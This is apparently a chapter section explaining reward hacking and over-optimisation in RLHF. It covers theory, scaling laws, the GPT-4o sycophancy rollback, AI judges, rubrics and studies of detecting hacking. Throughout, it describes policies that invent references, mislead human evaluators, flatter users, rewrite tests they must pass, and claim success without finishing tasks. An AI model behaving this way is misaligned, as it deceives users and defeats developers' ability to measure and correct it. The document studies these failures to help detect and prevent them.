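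Reward hacking is harder to rule out for language models because a policy can spread its probability over answers in any proportions. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all such policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. A policy's average reward is a sum of its answer probabilities, each weighted by that answer's reward. If neither reward is constant and the two sets of weights differ by more than scale and an added constant, some small shift in the probabilities will raise one sum and lower the other.

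A reward model can be hacked even if its accuracy is 100%, meaning that it ranks every pair of answers correctly. Suppose three answers are worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reward model scores them 1, 0.9 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 0.6 in both score and true value. A policy that always gives the middle answer has a higher score, 0.9, but a lower true value, 0.5.

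Unhackable proxies exist when policies are chosen from a fixed, finite list. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this result with a correction that excludes some special lists. The result gives little reassurance about RLHF, which adjusts probabilities continuously.

Since nearly every reward model is hackable in this sense, calling one hackable doesn't help a developer choose between them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition that starts from a base policy, such as the model before RLHF. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and a policy trained on the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally, but the policy that maximises average speed does worse than typical human drivers.

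### Three answers and a falling temperature

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which a useful score becomes harmful. A policy has three possible answers to a prompt. The reward model scores each answer as 0.6 times its true quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that raters happened to reward but that doesn't make an answer better. The descriptions in this table are only illustrations.

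| Answer | Share at the start | True quality | Spurious feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and accurate | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Vague | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| False, with invented references | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward model would pass most validation tests. On the starting policy's answers, its scores correlate with true quality at 0.88, and it picks the better of two different answers 92% of the time. But all its mistakes involve the answer with invented references, which it scores highest.

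As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(answer) · e^(score/λ)

where λ is the size of the penalty, written β earlier. It is also called the temperature, and lowering it means optimising harder. Gans gives the average quality at the start and its limit of 0.4 as λ approaches zero. The values in between follow from the formula.

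| λ | Accurate | Vague | Invented references | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 92% | 2% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 90% | Under 1% | 10% | 0.622 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 77% | Under 1% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
| 0.004 | 14% | Under 1% | 86% | 0.637 | 0.47 |

At first, the policy gains most by replacing vague answers with accurate ones, which score 0.14 higher. Once the vague answers have almost gone, the policy can raise its score only by replacing accurate answers with invented references, which score 0.02 higher. At λ = 0.1, that difference multiplies the odds of the false answer by 1.2. At λ = 0.004, it multiplies them by 148, which outweighs the accurate answer's initial advantage of about 25 to 1.

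Quality peaks at a λ of about 0.035. Below that, the score keeps rising while quality falls, so the policy is over-optimised. By the standard of *Correlated Proxies*, the policy at λ = 0.004 is hacking, but the policy at λ = 0.01 isn't yet, because its average quality is still above the original 0.74. A developer who reads individual answers would object much earlier, when one answer in ten has invented references.

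### Noise, and answers unlike any that people rated

Errors in a score don't always make quality fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals true quality plus independent random noise. If both follow a normal distribution and the noise averages zero, then

expected quality = average + (score − average) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

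If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is typically only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are luck. High scores therefore tend to overstate quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

Quality falls only if the reward model's errors are worse among the answers that training favours. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length may give even higher scores to answers far longer than any that people rated, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues think that such failures cause most of the decline they measured.

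Length might also correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long. Padding an answer would then raise its score without making it more informative. Finally, a policy might manipulate its grader on purpose. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their measurements might not hold for stronger ones.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a "gold" model and defined its score as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

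The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

α and β are fitted numbers, and β isn't the KL penalty. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β brings the decline sooner. The gain is gone when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak on the best-of-n curve, and about 7.4 times on the reinforcement-learning curve. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after sampling up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

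Larger proxy reward models had a smaller β and reached a higher peak. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, though training four times on the same ones changed nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, perhaps because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

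Later work found the same pattern in methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted well, and a quadratic in d about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. Policies trained with the generative reward models described earlier also improved and then got worse.

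Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for the effect of the number of ratings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that with M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

They model answer quality as random draws from a bell curve. The best of n draws is about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, which gives the term in M. Staying within a KL divergence of K is like choosing among about e^K answers, which gives the term in K. Once K exceeds log M, further optimisation can't reliably find better answers, because the ratings don't contain enough information to identify them.

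Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold score depends on M, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, growth with √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, growth with log M explained 99.0%, and growth in proportion to M explained 57.1%. The exact form is therefore uncertain for that proxy, but √log M fitted better than log M for two larger proxies when the labels were free of noise. When added noise reversed about a third of the labels, the fit dropped to around 95 or 96%.

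If this rule is right, ratings have sharply diminishing returns. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √log M by only 41%. The rule also implies that developers with few ratings should stop optimising early. But Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy, rather than training one by reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method doesn't apply to the other.

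All these gold models stand in for the raters, so the curves measure how far the score departs from the ratings. The experiments cannot show whether the ratings are accurate. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured both human approval and correctness. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In another, it wrote a program. The researchers knew which outputs were correct because the questions had known answers and the programs had thorough tests.

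The researchers trained the question-answering model with two different reward models, one trained on votes in Chatbot Arena and the other on human judgements of answers and arguments from this task. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated their evaluators, who usually wrote two or three simple tests.

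Then 35 people judged answers, with three minutes for each and the story available to read, and 10 students judged programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
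| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Correctness hardly changed after RLHF, but the model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. Its programs became harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that evaluators looked for.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the set-up caused much of this. They inspected the code and found that the reward models scored answers without access to the story. The policy received only the beginning of the story, which in roughly 87% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Neither model had enough information to identify the right answers, so training could reward little except how convincing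 an argument sounded.

Their ICLR Blogposts article also describes a rerun of the Chatbot Arena version. With a newer policy model, the full stories and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF. When they removed most of each story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the score rose, so the missing text doesn't explain the whole difference between the two studies. They reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

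People did accept more of the wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, and that result still holds for those models. The experiment is weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but good evidence about what can happen when a grader can't check the facts. That situation is common outside the laboratory. For example, a reward model can't check a summary of a medical consultation if it has no record of what was said.

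### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published that May, the update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

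The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user feedback had probably added to the problem, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch. OpenAI later called launching it the wrong decision and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

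Modelling the clicks more accurately would not have helped much. Many users liked the answers, so a reward model that predicted their clicks perfectly would still have favoured agreement. The clicks recorded whether an answer pleased someone at the time, but OpenAI wanted answers that served people well.

### Signs of a hack during training

The score can rise whether or not the policy is hacking the reward model, so a rising score is no evidence against hacking. To detect hacking, a developer should test the current policy throughout training with fresh human judgements and questions whose answers are known independently. If the score rises while human approval falls, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the reward model. If the score and approval both rise but correctness doesn't, the policy may be exploiting the raters' mistakes.

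Reading the highest-scoring answers also helps, because hacks should be most common there. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys the hacks developers have found. The simplest exaggerate surface features such as length, formatting or agreement with the user. In others, the model fabricates reasoning that ends in an acceptable answer, or exploits a particular judge's blind spots. A model that can use tools may also tamper with the evaluation, for example by rewriting the tests its program has to pass. A developer who counts references, words and apologies at each stage of training has a good chance of noticing the surface changes, but detecting fabricated reasoning requires someone who can check it.

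### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty is the usual defence against over-optimisation. In the three-answer example, a λ of about 0.035 gives the best result, but a developer could find that value only by measuring true quality. The penalty also limits how far the policy moves but does not affect whether it moves in a good direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

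In their experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had the same gold score as those trained without it but a higher proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. They caution that this finding may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds generally, a developer could get the same benefit by saving copies of the policy during training and choosing the one that people judge best.

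### Combining several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models, like averaging raters, removes only the errors that they don't share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much this limits the benefit. Suppose J reward models each have errors of variance σ², with an average correlation of ρ between them. The variance of the error in their average score is then

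σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance to a fifth. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to three-fifths, and even a hundred models reduce it slightly less than two independent ones would. Reward models trained on the same ratings, or built on the same language model, are likely to have correlated errors. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, although some faults were still common to every member. In those experiments, ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward training than when they differed only in that training.

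Disagreement between reward models can reveal only the errors they don't share. Suppose five reward models all score an answer with invented references 2 points too high. The scores would be the same if the answer really were 2 points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart, so the developer needs outside evidence of quality. A stronger AI judge isn't enough, because its errors can look like errors that all the reward models share. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures whose errors are independent, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

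*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) uses a small sample of questions with known true rewards to choose how much weight each reward model gets. A model that is wrong more often than right can get a negative weight. This made selection more robust on visual questions and school mathematics, which have definite answers. The method would be harder to apply to advice or comfort, and correlated errors still limit how much extra reward models can help.

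### Collecting new ratings as the policy changes

Reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, so developers can ask people to rate the current policy's answers and fit a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve, without testing it. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Covering a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, then gives

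gold score = d(α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance where a single round would peak, two rounds give about 1.7 times the gain of one, and four rounds about 2.4 times. The formula must fail for large k, since it implies that the gain grows without limit. New rounds also don't remove errors from ordinary noise, which are part of α.

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, update the reward model continually without new human ratings. Their reward model receives the policy's internal activations as an extra input. At each step, it also learns from pairs of the answers it scored highest and lowest. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers, their method raised the policy's win rate by 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points over ordinary training. This result isn't evidence about fresh human ratings. If the reward model overvalues invented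 references, it will label the answers that contain them as better, and the update will reinforce that error.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a reward function and proves that the best policy for the corrected reward does no worse than the reference policy on the true reward. The corrected reward therefore isn't hackable by the standard of *Correlated Proxies*. A policy could still meet that standard after losing most of an earlier improvement over the reference policy.

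New ratings can fix a score that no longer matches the raters' judgments, but they can't correct a mistake that the raters share. If people prefer flattering answers, each new round of ratings will show the same preference. Wang, Tian and colleagues warn that policies and graders that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. To fix this, developers have to change who the raters are, what they can check, or what they are asked. Some developers use AI judges or written rubrics for part of the rating, but a policy can hack those too.

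### Is a hack an error?

Calling an answer a hack assumes a standard other than the score. Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking in terms of two reward functions. If the score were the only standard, the two would be identical and nothing could be hacked. Developers have good reason to judge a policy by what they intended, but that doesn't show that the policy's internal states represent the intended concept.

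An answer that makes a false claim about a flu vaccine and cites invented references is an error when read as English, however high its score. It is less clear whether anything inside the policy is in error.

Suppose the score determines what the policy's internal states represent. A state that leads the policy to add references then represents that references will score well, and since they do, the hack is a success. This reading explains why hacks follow a pattern. Hacked answers all have features that the reward model overvalues, whereas ignorance about vaccines would produce many kinds of mistakes. The hacks should also change if developers replace that reward model and train again. The reading is less good at explaining the earlier part of training, when the policy in the three-answer example mostly replaced vague answers with accurate ones. If the policy had learned only what this reward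 model scores highly, we would have no reason to expect it to stay accurate under a grader with different flaws.

Now suppose the intended concept determines the content, so that the state represents the answer as accurate. The hack is then an error. This reading explains why the early gains might carry over to new questions and new graders, and why correcting a hack seems like repairing the policy rather than giving it a new task. But it doesn't explain why these errors become more common with training. We normally expect practice to reduce mistakes, but here further training produced them because they raised the score.

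A third possibility is that the raters' opinions determine content, and only one of the two kinds of gap distinguishes this from the view that the score does. When Gao and colleagues trained a policy past its peak, the proxy score rose while the gold model, which stood in for the raters, scored the answers lower. Those answers were successes if the proxy score determines content and errors if the ratings do. GPT-4o's flattery pleased many of the people whose clicks helped to train it, so it was a success by both of these standards and an error only by OpenAI's. Such a case can't show whether a policy's states are about the score or about the raters' approval.

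As the discussion of teleosemantics suggested, one reading need not fit every state in a policy. An answer with invented references could therefore come from a policy in which no state misrepresents anything. The policy has correct information about the vaccine but doesn't use it, and the state that adds the references is about what the reward model favours. Alternatively, training may have corrupted the information, in which case the policy does misrepresent the vaccine. Both policies would write the same false sentence. Telling them apart requires checking whether the correct information is still there, and whether the policy is reward-seeking, meaning that its answers depend on what it believes the grader rewards.

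## Replacing or assisting human raters

Human judgement takes time. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 1,019 recordings of AI agents using computers. People spent about 800 hours labelling and checking them, or roughly 47 minutes per recording. A modest training run on such tasks needs 51,200 verdicts, which would take people about 40,000 hours at that rate. People also can't always check what they are rating.

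Developers use graders that need no new human ratings, such as automatic checks, AI judges that follow written principles, and rubrics that split quality into separate items. People still supply part of each grader, for example the expected result of a test or the wording of a principle.

### Unit tests and known answers

A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the result with the one a person expects. Suppose a policy has to write a program that returns the larger of two numbers, and the tests use the pairs (2, 5), (1, 3) and (4, 7). A program that always returns the second number would pass all three tests but fail on (7, 4).

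Here the program's behavior determines the test result, which determines the score, which in turn shapes the policy's output. No rater's belief comes in between, so the faulty program would earn the same reward even if every programmer disliked it. People supply only the inputs and the expected results. By the teleosemantic argument, training on such tests selects states in the policy for tracking what programs do, at least on the inputs tested. The training doesn't change what the policy's words mean, so if the policy adds a comment saying that the faulty program returns the larger number, the comment is false however many tests the program passes.

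*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) points out that a false pass does more harm than a rater's occasional mistake. A weak test rewards the same wrong program every time the policy writes it, so the error doesn't average out. The exercises in MBPP, a standard set of programming tasks, have three tests each, and a stricter version has roughly a hundred, but even a hundred tests can't prove a program correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore examines how to train a policy when a check can reliably reject some bad answers but can't certify good ones.

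Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject other solutions that work.

Tests also leave out things that programmers care about. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. The maintainers were also an imperfect standard, since they approved only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. METR reports AI results as a share of that figure, so a system with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%.

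For questions with known answers, the check compares the policy's answer with a key. Unlike the answer to a sum, a country's capital can change, so a key to capital cities records what somebody once believed, like the old atlas in the Kraków story. The software that makes the comparison can also have bugs. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, generated trick answers and ran them through deliberately faulty checkers and stricter ones. The faulty checkers repeatedly accepted wrong answers that the stricter ones rejected. An existing maths checker also accepted some partial answers that failed Ray's stricter rule. A developer can run this kind of test before training gives the policy a chance to learn the bug.

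### AI judges and written principles

No program can check whether the sentence "the injected flu vaccine contains no live virus" is true by running it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke. For tasks like these, developers often use another language model to rate the outputs.

In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human ratings of harmlessness with a language model's. They wrote a list of about ten principles, which they called a constitution. A model trained to be helpful answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. In one example, it first recommended an app for hacking a neighbour's wifi and then advised against hacking it. Bai and colleagues trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers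 and had it write two answers to each harmful request. A language model then chose the answer that better fitted a principle. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, together with human ratings of helpfulness, and trained the policy on its scores. Crowdworkers, who were told to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, preferred the resulting policy to policies trained on human ratings of harm.

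In this chain, what the judge learned in training and how it interprets a principle replace the rater's belief and choice. People still supply the principles. Much of what the judge learned also came from people, through human text and often through earlier human ratings, so it may repeat those raters' misreadings of a word such as "helpful".

Short principles leave much of the interpretation to the judge. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of "be safe", which one judge might take to mean refusing almost everything, and uses several judges with different leanings to make such readings less likely to prevail. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) found that a very short constitution made a policy almost as harmless as a more specific one, but warned that relying on a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model. More detailed rules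 have drawbacks too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's 2026 constitution treats rules as more predictable than judgement but liable to work badly in situations nobody foresaw.

The principles may not express what people want, either. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that most people will endorse "respect autonomy" without having thought about it, and might respond differently to "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users". They suggest asking people about such pairs to see whether their answers are consistent.

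An AI judge's choice doesn't give the flu sentence its meaning, any more than a human rater's does, but the judge's approval becomes another possible target for the policy. A judge that knows more about vaccines than most raters may lead the policy closer to the facts. However, one judge's mistake affects every label it produces, while forty contractors will make at least some different mistakes. If the judge and the policy started as the same pretrained model, they may share a false belief that nothing in training would correct.

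### Rubrics

A rubric replaces one overall verdict with a list of items, each with a weight. In the version that Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe, a judge decides whether an answer meets each item, and

score = (weight of good items present + weight of bad items absent) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for the flu question has four items.

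| Item | Weight | Short accurate answer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the injected vaccine can't cause flu | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions a sore arm or mild fever | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | No | Yes |
| Cites an invented reference (bad) | 3 | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10/12 = 0.83 | 9/12 = 0.75 |

Without the last item, the short answer would score 7/9, or 0.78, and the longer one would score 1. A rubric defines the intended concept in words, but people have to think of the right items and weights, and the judge has to apply them.

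*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 items. A language model drafted the items, and the researchers revised them over several rounds. Harsh feedback and soft feedback are separate items, so a higher score on either always means more of that behaviour. Sycophancy has its own test, because a model may agree with a user who is right. The judge compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance has changed.

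Gaebler and colleagues used 89 of the items in their experiments and chose the weights that best predicted an AI model's rankings of answers. The same model scored the items and was later the one they trained. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. After they changed the weights to penalise it, the trained models were much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on new topics. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same bias without anyone noticing. The experiment gives little evidence about how reliable the rubric would remain during long reinforcement learning, because they trained each model to imitate the highest-scoring of a fixed set of answers.

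Mahmoud and colleagues used reinforcement learning and separated the judge's errors from gaps in the rubric. They measured the share of rubric items newly credited to the policy that three stronger AI judges unanimously rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training when a weak judge supplied the reward, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger judge. The most common error was giving full credit for an item with two requirements when the answer met only one.

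Applying the rubric correctly didn't solve the whole problem. When the stronger judge supplied the reward, the three reference judges preferred the trained policy's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts if they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% if they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by about 1.1 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded answers for including something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. All the graders were AI models, so the result shows a conflict between two kinds of AI judgement. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the reference judges with medical and science experts on single rubric items, but not on these overall preferences.

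One remedy is to mix graders. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a program to check every rubric item that a program can check, and shows the AI judge only the evidence it needs for the rest.

### A bias planted on purpose

Policies can accidentally learn to exploit an AI judge. In experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a policy learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept failed attempts. Adding a style check stopped this. Such cases are hard to study because researchers rarely know an answer's true quality, all the judge's biases, or when the exploitation began.

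Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting a bias themselves. A "clean" judge scored each answer by a rubric. A second judge looked for one irrelevant feature, and the answer earned an extra 0.5 if it had the feature:

reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

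The features were certain words, warm closing phrases, self-praise and a three-part format. For each feature, Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. They counted hacking as starting at the training step where the average bonus was large enough and the feature was common enough among the highest-scoring answers. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried twelve combinations of cut-offs and used the most frequent result.

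| Feature rewarded | Instructions: hacking began at step | Test score | Health: hacking began at step | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 31.7 | | 42.8 |
| None | | 33.3 | | 47.4 |
| Certain words | 116 | 27.3 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Warm closing | No hacking | | 68 | 43.2 |
| Three-part format | 301 | 27.3 | No hacking | |
| Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 | 460 | 36.1 |

The policies learned a feature sooner if it already tended to appear in good answers early in training. Warm closings were about equally common in good and bad health answers, and the policy was exploiting them by step 68. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and took hundreds of steps to learn. In the two runs without hacking, the feature was probably too rare for the policy to discover in time. On health questions, the policies that learned certain words or warm closings still did slightly better than before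 training, so the bias removed only part of the improvement.

Praise at the end of a bad health answer is false, but it still earned the bonus, so the behaviour could depend on the bonus rather than on the answer's quality.

To test detection, Wang and colleagues gave several AI systems the prompts, outputs, rubrics and total scores from the six hacked runs, but not the clean scores. The best was an agent that compared early and late outputs, guessed what had changed, measured it with small programs and narrowed down when the change happened. It missed the reference step by an average of 20 steps. Simple monitors that read three examples from each of 16 fixed steps missed the hacking in three of the six runs, even when they could see the scores. A version of the agent identified when one case of self-praise began to within one step but described it as a formatting trick, so a developer should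 still read the outputs before deciding on a fix. All six runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### What 24 checks can support

To see whether the clean judge agreed with people, Wang and colleagues sampled 24 evaluation steps from different runs. Two of the researchers split the work and scored the answers by the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

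The finding that policies learned the planted features doesn't depend on this check. The gap between the full reward and the clean score is the bonus, which would be the same however badly the clean judge measured quality. Five of the researchers also labelled 120 answers for how strongly each showed the feature. They didn't know when in training the policy had written each answer, and they agreed closely.

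The claim that quality stopped rising or fell depends on the clean judge, and the check on that judge is limited. An average error doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low. If the judge scored answers 0.095 too low before the hacking and 0.095 too high afterwards, the average error would match the one reported, but quality would have fallen by 0.19 while the clean score stayed level. Twenty-four steps spread over eight runs would give three per run, too few to compare the judge's errors before and after hacking began. A random sample of 24 would also miss a fault that affected one step in ten about 8% of the time. Because the researchers split the work, the check doesn't measure how much two people would have differed.

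The check therefore supports using the clean judge as a rough guide to quality across the runs, but not as a measure of how much quality changed in any one run. The lower test scores are separate evidence that hacking did harm.

A larger sample isn't enough by itself to validate an AI judge. For *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), one author labelled 720 items and agreed with the AI judge on 98.8% of them. But that author knew the study's hypotheses, and the paper acknowledges a risk of confirmation bias.

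*Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) used its human labels more efficiently. Two AI judges marked 3,000 answers and disagreed on 252. One author labelled those 252 and another 252 on which the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. Each label in the second group was weighted about eleven times as heavily because it represented about eleven answers. The human labels matched one judge 91.4% of the time and the other 90.0%. They also showed that the first judge tended to be too strict and the second too lenient, which an average error would have hidden.

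### How well AI judges match people

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges on three sets of labelled answers. On MT-Bench, which records experts' preferences, a judge with 85% agreement had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.48. If there were two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The further drop to 0.48 probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure excludes.

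Judges that agreed well with preferences didn't always judge correctness well. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is right. Consistent judges could also be biased. Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdicts, yet it favoured one position in the pair about 69% of the time. A developer can find this bias without human labels by showing the judge each pair in both orders.

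How closely an AI judge agrees with people also depends on the concept being rated. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), an AI judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.56 for how technical an answer was and 0.42 for how helpful it was. The judge still agreed with the average human score more closely than individual people agreed with each other.

Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges on their recordings of computer use. Three people had labelled each recording independently, and senior reviewers settled the quarter on which they disagreed. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of all recordings and 69.7% of the 284 hardest. About 70% of the hardest attempts had failed, so a judge that rejected all of them would have scored about the same on that subset, but Claude Opus 4.8 also recognised about 70% of the successes.

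In two-thirds of their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task, typically because the agent claimed to have finished it. Removing the agents' written thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while varying which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5 to 7%. So information about what had happened reached the judges largely through the agent's own account, much as the rater in the CUDA example saw only a log. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to claim success without finishing the task.

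A majority vote of the best three judges was only about one percentage point more accurate than the best judge alone. At least one judge was right on 99% of recordings, but a developer wouldn't know which one to believe.

Sun and colleagues also trained a cheaper judge on recordings where several strong judges agreed. It caught 57.6% of the hard failures, up from 14.1% before training, and 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68, compared with about $4,000 using Claude Opus 4.8. No person labelled its training data, so it may have learned mistakes that all the strong judges shared. The researchers needed the human labels to measure how well it worked.

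Each kind of grader needs its own comparison with people, preferably on answers from the current policy.

| Grader | What it tracks | How it fails | How to check it against people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to ratings | Features that predicted raters' choices | Overvalues surface features and misjudges unfamiliar answers | Collect new ratings of the policy's answers |
| Unit tests | What a program does on the tested inputs | Wrong programs pass, and unusual but valid ones fail | Have programmers review samples of passes and failures |
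| Answer key | Whether an answer matches the recorded one | The key is wrong or out of date, or the matching software has a bug | Have experts recheck the key and read accepted and rejected answers |
| AI judge with written principles | The judge's reading of the principle, given what it knows and sees | Repeats one bias everywhere and believes claims of success | Have several independent people label answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and record the direction of each error |
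| Rubric with an AI judge | The items that the judge credits, by weight | Credits half-met items and has no penalty for faults that nobody listed | Have people mark single items, then compare whole answers without the rubric |

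## Testing whether a trained model follows the concept or its grader

If a grader always prefers the accurate answer, a policy that aims at accuracy and a policy that aims at the grader's approval will give the same answers. Developers can tell the two apart only when their aims lead to different behaviour.

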